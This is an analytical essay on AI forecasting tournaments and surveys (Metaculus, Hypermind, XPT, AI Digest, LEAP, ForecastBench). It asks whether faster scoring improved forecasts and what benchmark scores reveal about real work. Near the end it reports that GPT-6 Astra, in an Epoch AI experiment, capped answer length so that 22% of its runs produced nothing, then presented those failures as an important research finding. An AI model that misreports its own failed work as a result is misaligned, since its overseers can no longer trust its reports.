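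Some of the same people also took part in several of these projects. Eli Lifland competed in the medium-term round of Metaculus' tournament, published his own forecasts for Steinhardt's contest, and then helped write and resolve the AI Digest survey. Peter Wildeford entered both the Metaculus round and the AI Digest survey. A few dozen committed forecasters and one large foundation could have sustained most of this activity, at least until LEAP brought in several hundred academics, company employees and policy researchers. LEAP is better evidence that the practice had spread, although its members joined by invitation and most had no part in choosing the questions.

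### The AGI-date questions stayed

Several projects that added short-run questions kept asking about AGI. In the XPT, the superforecasters gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* also reports that they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed.

AI Digest's 2025 survey asked respondents by what year there would be an even chance that machines could do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half answered 2030 or earlier. The question was in the background section, and the answers would not be scored at the end of the year. The organisers used them to compare respondents who expected human-level AI soon with those who did not.

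LEAP's version was a full forecasting question. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

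Resolving the question by a vote of the panel avoids relying on specific tasks, like those involving Atari games and model cars in the Metaculus questions. But forecasters then have to predict what a few hundred colleagues will think as well as what AI will be able to do. FRI evidently saw no need to choose between this kind of question and benchmark questions, since the same survey included two on METR time horizons.

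### Stated reasons and inferred ones

When the early projects began, organisers had very little evidence of how accurate past AI forecasts had been. Metaculus opened its tournament in 2020 and Steinhardt his contest in 2021, while the first benchmark results from the contest came at the end of June 2022. The earliest review of resolved AI questions that Prieto cites is from July 2021, and it found only weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters were biased in either direction. The dates therefore don't support the explanation that these projects used the new questions because forecasters had misjudged AI and organisers wanted to expose mistakes sooner.

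Nor did the organisers give this reason. Metaculus spoke of datasets and better aggregation when it launched its tournament, and AI Digest of the debate over a slowdown. Murphy and colleagues had more of a record to draw on by 2025, and they list five weaknesses of earlier surveys:

- the samples were narrow or unrepresentative;
- a single survey could not follow changes of opinion;
- the questions were ambiguous;
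- nobody could check long-term forecasts soon enough to use them;
- respondents had little time and little incentive to be accurate.

The list does not include mistaken forecasts. When FRI reported on LEAP's programming question, it mentioned that XPT forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress, but only as context for a new result.

Commentators have offered a related explanation, that organisers were turning away from AGI because the concept is too vague. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology writer, contrasts vague claims about AGI with LEAP's specific, testable hypotheses. The organisers themselves said something similar about testing. But the contrast explains a move from AGI to benchmarks less well, because his example of a testable question, when self-driving cars will provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips, isn't about a benchmark, and LEAP asked its own AGI question a few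 months later. Ezra Karger, who leads the project, gave a more practical reason in remarks to *The Economist* that Wladawsky-Berger quotes. He said that "good forecasts matter" if AI might automate a good part of office work or use a tenth of America's electricity.

Past forecasting misses prompted some later additions. After the first year of his contest, Steinhardt argued that machine-learning researchers would probably have done worse than the forecasters, and he invited any who disagreed to register predictions for the following year. He also registered his own. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares his forecasts for MATH and MMLU with those from Metaculus, Hypermind and the XPT.

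The clearest case came in August 2023, after Prieto had found that Metaculus forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. In the discussion of Prieto's review, Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, asked him whether they would do so again. Prieto was about 80% confident that the bias had been real up to then, but thought forecasters had probably begun to correct it. A few days later, Mühlbacher replied with a new Metaculus question on how much the Community Prediction would continue to underestimate AI benchmark progress, and thanked Prieto for inspiring it. The new question depended on benchmark questions that were already open.

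## Did faster scoring make the forecasts better?

Forecasts of benchmark scores were more accurate for 2025 than for 2022, but there is little evidence that faster scoring caused the improvement. The forecasters and the tests were different, and most of the 2025 group answered just after a new model had raised two of the scores they were predicting. Several forecasts for 2026 have since looked too cautious.

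### The Metaculus tournament

By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions in Metaculus' Forecasting AI Progress tournament had clear answers. Prieto compared those answers with the Metaculus Prediction, an aggregate that gives more weight to forecasters with good records, as it stood when each question closed. Across all 69 he found no bias towards fast or slow progress, but only because forecasters expected too little improvement on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and the number of research papers, and these errors offset each other. Some of the misses had little to do with AI. For example, forecasters expected graphics-chip performance per dollar in January 2022 to be nearly three times what it was, and Prieto attributes this to the jump in chip prices after the pandemic.

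Thirty-two of the 69 questions were about benchmarks. AI systems beat the forecasters' 75th percentile on 15 of them, whereas accurate percentiles would produce eight. Most of these misses were small in absolute terms. On COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs, the median forecast for June 2021 was 57.4 and the result was 58.7. This was a bad miss only because forecasters placed the middle half of their probability between 57.3 and 57.6. They had in effect predicted that nobody would beat the existing record, but a paper that beat it came out about a month after the question closed.

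A few benchmark forecasts were far too high. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the Atari game from the weak AGI question, the median forecast for February 2023 was about 1.5 million points, and the question resolved at 43,791. Forecasters underestimated benchmarks on average, but raising every forecast to correct for that would have made this one even worse.

The average log score was 0.701. On the scale Prieto used, higher is better, and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the permitted range scores zero. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero, but the overall average was lower than the 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. The platform's smaller AI series of 2019 and early 2020 also did better, averaging 1.766 on its numerical questions, though its questions may have been easier and its forecasters were a more select group.

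Prieto found no sign that accuracy fell as the wait for an answer grew from under a year to about two years, but his estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall. The 95% interval for the effect of one extra day runs from −0.002 to +0.002, so an extra year could have worsened scores by up to 0.73 points, which is more than the average score.

Entrants had little chance to learn about benchmarks from the tournament, because its questions about February 2023 had closed by April 2021, two months before the first benchmark questions were due to resolve.

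In 2023, Metaculus staff analysed a larger set of 152 resolved AI questions. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. For the 88 numerical questions they used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{outcome ≤ x})² dx

Here the possible answers run from 0 to 1, F(x) is the forecaster's probability that the result would be x or less, and the second term is 1 if the result was x or less and 0 otherwise. The integral is the Brier score averaged over every threshold the question could have used. The Community Prediction scored 0.096, and an even spread of probability would have scored 0.172 (lower is better).

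Those questions also covered topics such as legislation and company strategy, so the overall scores could be good even if the benchmark forecasts were poor. Peter Mühlbacher, one of the analysts, added in the discussion that the worst numerical forecasts had been overconfident. The COCO forecast was also overconfident. Its median was only slightly low, but it gave almost no probability to a new record.

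### One day in June 2022

The first results from Steinhardt's Hypermind contest came due on 30 June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, which should contain nine results in ten. Only the forecast for adversarial CIFAR-10 was too high.

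The size of the forecasting error on MATH depended on a single day. Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on the deadline, 30 June, apparently by coincidence. The previous record was about 7%. If the deadline had been 29 June, the same forecasts would have been nearly six points too high, and people might now cite the contest as an example of excessive optimism about AI and mathematics.

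The coincidence only partly excuses the forecast, which was made ten months ahead and should have allowed for a jump. Few systems had attempted MATH by 2021, so nobody had much idea how quickly a serious effort would raise the score. One reader of the results pointed to LAMBADA, an older language test on which the record had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

Hypermind's limits on how widely forecasters could spread their probability don't explain the miss either. Eli Lifland, who had published his own entries, said he would very likely have put his 95th percentile below 50.3% even without the limits. The Samotsvety group, which had no such limits, gave about a one-in-four chance that the record would exceed 50.3% even by 2026.

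Low pay may have contributed to the Hypermind forecasters' excessive caution. Between 60 and 70 people took part, so the prize money averaged about $20 per person for each benchmark and date. But the much better-paid Samotsvety forecasters were also too cautious, and Steinhardt admitted that he had expected less progress than the Hypermind forecasters did.

### The second year

The 2023 results are the closest thing to a test of whether Hypermind's forecasters learned, because the forecasters could revise their entries until 14 August 2022, six weeks after the surprising MATH result. The 2023 MATH result of 69.6% was inside their MATH range. GPT-4's MMLU score of 86.4% was far outside their MMLU range, as the previous year's result had been.

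The forecasters had also been warned. In July 2022 Steinhardt wrote that Hypermind's MMLU median, then 72.5%, looked too low, because combining the methods of two existing systems should already give about 74%. Some of the low forecasts may have been old ones that nobody had updated, in which case the problem was inattention. Either way, the MMLU forecast was still too low after a large public miss and a specific warning.

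Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023, which he recorded in July 2022, were much better. The results fell at the 41st percentile of his MATH distribution and the 66th percentile of his MMLU distribution. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats this as an improvement in researchers' calibration (the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen) while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress, but the evidence is weaker than that implies. Researchers recorded hardly any forecasts in the first year, and Steinhardt based his claim that they would have done badly on hallway conversations. He suggested two other reasons for the change: researchers who volunteer forecasts may be better than average, and people think harder when they have to write down a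 probability distribution. The superforecasters in his comparison had made forecasts for 2024, so in 2023 he could judge them only against newer Metaculus forecasts.

Steinhardt also checked his reasoning, which a score alone doesn't measure. He had named most of the sources of improvement on MATH, including better training and larger models, but had forgotten that larger models usually learn from more data and that a new record-holder might have less training in mathematics than the old one. Another method from the same research would have added about ten points to the MATH record, but it was ruled ineligible because it used training data that the contest didn't allow.

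Later rounds seem to have had less scrutiny. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) had 60 forecasters and closed on 29 June 2025. After it closed, Metaculus listed it as awaiting resolution, scheduled for 29 August. Forecasters get no feedback, even on a short-run question, until somebody resolves it.

### Superforecasters, experts and trend lines

The XPT's experts and superforecasters made their final forecasts four months after the Minerva result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

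| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four outcomes had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But much the same advances in language models led to all four, so the superforecasters' mistake was closer to one large misjudgement about language models than to four separate ones.

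Participants had some feedback. In the first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH record was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored. By the final stage in October they had raised it, but not nearly enough. At least one forecaster had cited the first results from Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress.

The experts' advantage was specific to AI. Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and their short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk. Forecasters also expected far more progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air than took place, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

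Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

This is weaker evidence against the AI forecasts than it seems, because many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and simple rules do well on those. Predicting no change on MATH would have been far off, since the record rose by 19 points in the year after Minerva. The trend rule is a more interesting comparison, because extending a line on a chart takes a few minutes and requires none of the expertise for which the organisers recruited their participants.

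### AI Digest's 2025 survey

The AI Digest survey for 2025 produced the best benchmark forecasts so far from a large group. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's review.

| Benchmark | Record when the survey opened | Record after o3 | Median forecast | Result | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
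| Cybench | 35% | no change | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | no change | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |

RE-Bench uses a different scale from the others. The starting code scores 0, a human expert's solution scores 1, and a system that outperforms the expert can score above 1.

The median respondent was almost exactly right on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. Epoch AI concluded that forecasters had been mostly right about benchmarks, and described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the reported result was 66.3%. That result was later corrected to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error, so Epoch AI's assessment is now slightly too favorable.

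The close match on RE-Bench may also be luck. The result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which weren't tested, might have done better. Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, roughly the highest average the tasks allow.

Respondents' reasons for their Cybench forecasts help explain the largest miss. Some described the test as hard without extrapolating from its past results. Many expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability because good results would attract scrutiny, but companies published them anyway.

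Respondents forecast a higher score on SWE-bench Verified than the actual result of about 81%. They had sensible reasons, since companies train their models to do well on it and scores on many tests rise quickly through the middle of the range. Epoch AI thought these arguments were broadly right and was puzzled by the result. It advised forecasters as a group not to change much in response.

Respondents did worse on the other questions. OpenAI raised three of its risk ratings during the year, and respondents' median probabilities for those increases were 60%, 65% and 30%. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' skill. Respondents also expected about half the revenue the AI companies reached.

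### Why was 2025 better?

Learning is one possible explanation for the improvement since 2022. By the end of 2024, people who followed AI forecasting had seen reports from Metaculus and Hypermind of underestimated benchmarks, and could have raised their forecasts in response. But this was AI Digest's first such survey, so none of its respondents had received a score from an earlier one. The respondents were also mostly junior, so few are likely to have taken part in the 2021 contests.

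A difference in who answered is easier to support. The XPT's AI experts gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, while its superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Hypermind's entrants were mostly generalists, whereas AI Digest's respondents followed AI closely and tended to expect rapid progress. Replacing generalists with respondents like AI Digest's should raise benchmark forecasts even if no individual has learned anything.

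Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the others and were slightly less accurate, though the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Because 90% of respondents expected human-level AI by 2040, the comparison can't show how accurate a group of sceptics would have been.

The announcement of o3 in December 2024 also helped forecasters. Anyone who answered the FrontierMath question in early December had to foresee a twentyfold rise in the score, but after the announcement the remaining rise was less than twofold.

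The AI Futures Project gives enough of the leaderboard for a rough check. Of the 413 people ranked, 138 answered before o3 and 275 afterwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, from the project's staff, came 41st overall and eighth among the early respondents, so eight of the top 41 had answered early. If timing had made no difference, about 14 would have. His colleague Thomas Larsen came 16th overall and 14th among the late respondents, so only two of the top 16 had answered early. Late respondents had a moderate advantage, but some early respondents still did very well.

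The later tests may simply have been easier to predict. In 2021 forecasters had only a handful of MATH results, and one new system scored seven times the previous record. By late 2024, companies were releasing capable models every few months and publishing scores on standard tests, such as SWE-bench Verified, with each release. More frequent results give forecasters more data for extrapolating a trend and make each jump smaller.

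Chance is hard to exclude, because a single model can move several benchmarks together. GPT-4 was behind both of Steinhardt's 2023 results, since it set the MMLU record itself and a version with extra training set the MATH record. The usual formula for the effective number of independent observations is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of questions and ρ is the correlation between the forecast errors on any two of them. With five questions and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives about 1.7. Nobody has measured the correlation for this survey, and 0.5 is only an illustration, but scores on the five tests tend to rise together, so five is certainly too many.

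The record for 2025 therefore amounts to perhaps two or three separate tests of forecasters' judgement, on which they did reasonably well. The published comparison also uses only medians, so it doesn't show whether the Cybench result fell within the range respondents thought plausible, the standard that the MATH and MMLU forecasts failed in 2022.

The change of forecasters and the o3 announcement are the most directly supported of these explanations. Learning may have contributed, but the results can be explained without it.

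### Forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey. On 14 January 2026 she forecast that the longest 50% METR time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at a little under five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She added a few hours in case progress had sped up.

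By early March she thought this much too low, as she explained on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. She now expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure it.

The new estimate was weak evidence on its own. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the low end would mean almost no progress since Opus 4.5. But Cotra, who by then worked at METR, had other reasons to revise. Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and AI agents had completed some very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks. Her revision is persuasive as a judgement about AI, but it may never receive a score because METR already has trouble measuring horizons this long.

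In August, on Planned Obsolescence, she reviewed ten other forecasts from January. Each pair of forecasts covered an easier task, which she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing in 2026, and a harder one, which she gave a 20% chance. AI systems had clearly done two of the easier tasks: playing a Pokémon game as well as a typical ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. They had probably also done a third easier task, making a simple visual novel. AI had not organised a wedding, but one of the harder tasks, writing a paper fit for a top mathematics journal, seemed to her to have been "beaten in spirit".

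Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The count doesn't establish this, because her probabilities implied about five successes by the end of December, and the two to four reached by mid-August are close to what steady progress would produce. Her conclusion is based on how easily AI passed some of the tasks, especially in mathematics. It is reasonable, but a proper scoring rule would not capture it.

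Staff at the AI Futures Project made a similar correction. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that coding had progressed faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the METR horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Part of the change came from METR revising its measurements, which made the past trend steeper.

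LEAP produced the clearest miss for 2026. When its spring survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The panel's median forecasts for the end of the year were 3 to 3.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged this when it published the results.

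The question was about the longest horizon any system would reach in 2026, so later results could only raise the answer. The public's median of 3 hours was already too low. The superforecasters' 3.5 hours could be right only if the record rose by less than half an hour in almost eight months. If the 80% horizon kept doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, it would reach 10 to 12 hours by the end of December. It would pass eight hours before then, a milestone the median superforecaster expected in 2028 and the median expert in 2030.

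AI company leaders, who have the greatest commercial interest in fast progress, were less wrong. Todd suggests adjusting their forecasts, since whatever they expected within six months usually arrived in six to 18 months.

### When will AI match the superforecasters?

LEAP's members have also forecast when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment reports that the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

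A trend line gave a much earlier date for AI catching up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 Brier points. The best AI score had improved by 0.015 in the year to October 2025, and at that rate AI would catch up in about November 2026. The 95% interval ran from January 2026 to November 2027, so even the superforecasters' median forecast was later than the end of the interval.

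In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems had probably caught up. Its test found no good evidence of a difference in accuracy between the superforecasters and the top system, from the company Cassi AI (p = 0.41). That doesn't prove there is no difference, and the LEAP question was about beating the superforecasters, so the result doesn't yet clearly resolve it.

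The comparison has other weaknesses, some of which the institute pointed out itself. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and AI systems have since answered different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a new round would fix the problem only temporarily. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial reason to defend them, but the objection is sound because a fixed human score will fall further behind systems that keep improving.

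On the ForecastBench questions drawn from prediction markets, entrants see the market price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with that price and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. After a correction for running so many tests, none was demonstrably more accurate, not even Cassi AI's or the superforecasters'. An entrant could therefore outscore most of the field by copying the market price.

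Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and bots answer in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. The professionals' lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. They still have some advantage as individuals, since four of the ten ranked above every bot.

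Two separate comparisons, with different weaknesses, found near equality in 2026. The dates predicted by the experts and the public look much too late, and the superforecasters' date of 2028 probably does too. Many respondents had doubted that beating the ForecastBench score would mean much, and some of those doubts have held up. But the doubts were mostly about why AI might reach that score early, so they don't justify having predicted a late date.

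### Did feedback teach anyone?

A fair test would give some forecasters their scores, withhold them from others, and compare the two groups on new questions. None of these projects reported such a test. The next best evidence comes from people who forecast repeatedly, and it is mixed. Hypermind's forecasters improved on MATH but failed again on MMLU. Steinhardt's early, informal forecasts were underestimates and his later ones were well calibrated, but he made only two of the later ones. Cotra had an excellent result in 2025 but abandoned her next forecast within two months.

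One year's feedback can also mislead forecasters. Kokotajlo and Larsen did worst in 2025 on RE-Bench, where they had expected more progress than occurred, and their colleague Jonas Vollmer also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. A forecaster who responded by lowering every coding forecast for 2026 would have made those forecasts less accurate, because progress then sped up. With so few independent results each year, a miss in one direction may be due more to the timing of a model release than to a forecaster's habits.

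The evidence from geopolitics is better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the US government's forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015, in which tracking accuracy identified people and methods that did much better than the baseline. Short-run AI questions could also identify good forecasters, even if they don't help anyone improve. However, the XPT's superforecasters were the best geopolitical forecasters, and they did worse than the experts on AI benchmarks. Identifying good AI forecasters would therefore have to rely on several years of AI questions.

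For now, forecasters would probably gain more from a good chart of past results than from their score on last year's forecasts. Trend extrapolation beat individual forecasters in the XPT and predicted when AI would catch up on ForecastBench better than the LEAP medians did. Neglecting it contributed to the Cybench miss. But no trend in 2021 pointed to 50% on MATH within a year, and the long-run METR trend looked too slow by March 2026.

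LEAP is well placed to run the missing experiment because it keeps surveying the same people. It could show a random half of its members their scores and see whether their next forecasts were better than the other half's. Even with several hundred members, the answer would take years, because one surprising model can make most of the panel wrong at once.

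## What does a benchmark forecast tell us about long-run AI progress?

A benchmark score is informative about long-run AI progress only if people who disagree about the long run would have predicted different scores, and often they would not have. Suppose one person expects machines to do most office work by 2030 and another expects this by 2070, but both expect the top score on a programming test to reach 90% next year. If it does, they will disagree about the long run as much as before.

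### Rigor and relevance

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Its subject is catastrophes that could wipe out humanity, but the trade-off also applies to AI progress. Long-run questions, such as when AGI will arrive, are strong on relevance, but forecasters may wait decades for a firm answer, and by then it may be too late to act on it. Short-run questions, such as what next year's SWE-bench Verified record will be, are strong on rigor because they get firm answers quickly, but people can reasonably doubt that the answers matter.

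Karger and his co-authors recommend a portfolio of both kinds. One of the two ways they suggest to get some rigor and some relevance at once is to ask clusters of short-run questions about early warning signs. Each sign should correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but weakly with the other signs, so that every answer adds new information. A set of five benchmark questions does badly on the second condition, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together.

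The other is reciprocal scoring, in which two teams of accurate forecasters each predict the median of the other team's forecasts. A team could predict the other's median forecast about a pandemic 25 years away and learn its score within days. In earlier experiments, forecasters who predicted each other's answers were often as accurate about actual outcomes as those who predicted the outcomes directly. But the teams may score well because they share a misconception, and the scores can't show whether they do.

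Both suggestions depend on some link between the near future and the distant future. In 2022 the three authors acknowledged that nobody knew how quickly such links weaken.

### When a short-run answer should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Take two invented views: on the fast view, AI will transform the economy within ten years, and on the slow view it will take several decades. After an event, the odds between them become

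new odds = old odds × P(event if the fast view is right) / P(event if the slow view is right)

In this example, the fast and slow views each start with a 50% chance of being right. If an event happens that was 70% likely under the fast view and 50% likely under the slow view, the ratio is 1.4 and belief in the fast view rises to 58%. If the event was 60% likely under the fast view and only 10% likely under the slow view, the ratio is 6 and belief rises to 86%. Five or six events of the first kind, all independent and all favoring the fast view, would have about as much effect as one of the second kind.

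A surprising result can be uninformative. If both views gave some score a 5% chance, the ratio is 1, and seeing that score should leave people as unsure between the views as before. An event also has to be reasonably likely to be worth asking about. Karger and colleagues point out that a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the chance of human extinction, but such an attack is so improbable that forecasters would almost certainly learn nothing from a question about it.

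They also give an invented example in which a benchmark is very informative. In it, AI has a 50% chance of scoring above 70% on the programming test APPS by 2030. If it does, the chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a year by 2045 is 45%, and if it doesn't, the chance is 10%. The risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 is between 1% and 20%, depending on both outcomes. Weighting each branch by its probability gives a 7.4% risk at the start, which becomes 13.4% if AI passes the APPS threshold and 1.4% if it doesn't.

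One test score therefore makes almost a tenfold difference to the risk, but only because of the numbers that the example assumes. Most of the difference comes from the catastrophe risks: 20% with fast growth and 8% without it if AI passes the mark, compared with 5% and 1% if it fails. The gap between the growth forecasts, 45% and 10%, adds the rest. To check whether a panel of forecasters really sees such gaps, the paper proposes an evidence ratio:

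evidence ratio = difference between the average forecasts on the two branches / average spread of forecasts within a branch

If forecasters on each branch typically differed by 10 points, the ratio for the growth question would be 3.5. If the first question were whether the Boston Red Sox would win the World Series, the ratio would be about zero. Even a high ratio shows only that forecasters believe the two questions are linked, and they may be wrong.

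People who have real disagreements about AI often make the same benchmark forecasts. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree in important part about how much benchmark progress means, rather than how fast it will be. If they would forecast the same scores for next year, the actual scores can't help an onlooker decide which of them is right.

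### Accurate forecasters with opposite views

The XPT allows a direct check because the same people answered short-run and long-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute split participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared each group's estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and views on long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An official could not have used the short-run scores to decide whether to worry about AI in 2100.

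The specialists were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and had an incentive to share their best arguments. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the accuracy scores mixed AI with subjects such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. On the AI outcomes alone, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6%, about 2.5 times the superforecasters' 9.7%. If those outcomes count as a single event, that ratio would raise a person's confidence in the experts' view of near-term AI progress, relative to the superforecasters' view, from 50% to about 72%.

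The short-run evidence wouldn't justify 72% confidence in the experts' view of extinction, because someone can expect very rapid progress and also expect people to keep control of the results. The evidence applies to extinction only to the extent that opinions about progress and danger are correlated.

One of the tournament's questions for 2030, which isn't about a benchmark, could separate the groups much more clearly. Experts gave a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, while superforecasters gave 1%. If he does, someone who began with equal confidence in the two groups would become 90% confident in the experts. If he doesn't, their confidence in the experts would fall only to 48%. The question could therefore provide strong evidence against the superforecasters' view, but only weak evidence against the experts'.

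In AI Digest's survey for 2025, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as the rest, so the results are even less help in judging which group is right about long-run progress.

### Close on benchmarks, far off on revenue

The same respondents came close on most of the five benchmarks but greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December's revenue multiplied by 12) was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

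Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI later put the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given almost $22 billion, so the old figure explains about two-fifths of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing nearly fivefold in a year, which few respondents expected.

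Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with total revenue for the year. Of the 33 who explained their revenue forecasts, only two had clearly made this mistake, though most explanations were too vague to tell.

Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey but missed revenue by almost as much. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had predicted only $17 billion, while overestimating nearly every benchmark. She noted that conventional wisdom says people do the reverse, underestimating benchmark progress and overestimating how useful AI will be. Respondents also expected about 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

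A forecaster who knew all five benchmark results in advance could still have been wrong about revenue by a factor of two. Epoch AI suggests that people forecast real-world effects less well partly because they have less good data to extrapolate from, and it recommends collecting more. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness because it depends on prices and on how much customers hope to gain later. Still, the forecasting error is hard to reconcile with the simple view that AI does well on tests and is useless everywhere else.

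### Why scores and useful work diverge

Benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that a program can score. On RE-Bench, for example, a system gets quick, clear feedback on whether its code has improved. Researchers in a company, by contrast, may have to work on several projects at once, in codebases with millions of lines, and may not know for months whether an idea was good.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay about METR's time horizon, argues that testing AI on tasks a program can mark makes it look more capable than it is. To write an automatic test, somebody must already know what a correct solution looks like, and such problems are usually easier than ones where nobody knows. Developers can also train a system on any task that a program can mark, so the tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark are the ones on which current training methods work best. The essay compares forecasting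 transformative AI from simple tasks to forecasting the moon landing from the speed of Stone Age canoes.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, add that benchmark designers often want to compare new systems with older ones, so they have little reason to set a threshold score that corresponds to doing a job properly. Developers may also prepare a system for a particular test, as a school prepares pupils for a college entrance exam.

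Epoch AI tried to avoid these problems by using its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. The leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

That doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues note that the models may have met the easier requirements, and that a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of its runs produced no answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

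In November Epoch AI published results for newer models, including the two with the highest scores on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees. So even a perfect forecast of the top index score would not have shown whether the leading models could do Epoch AI's work.

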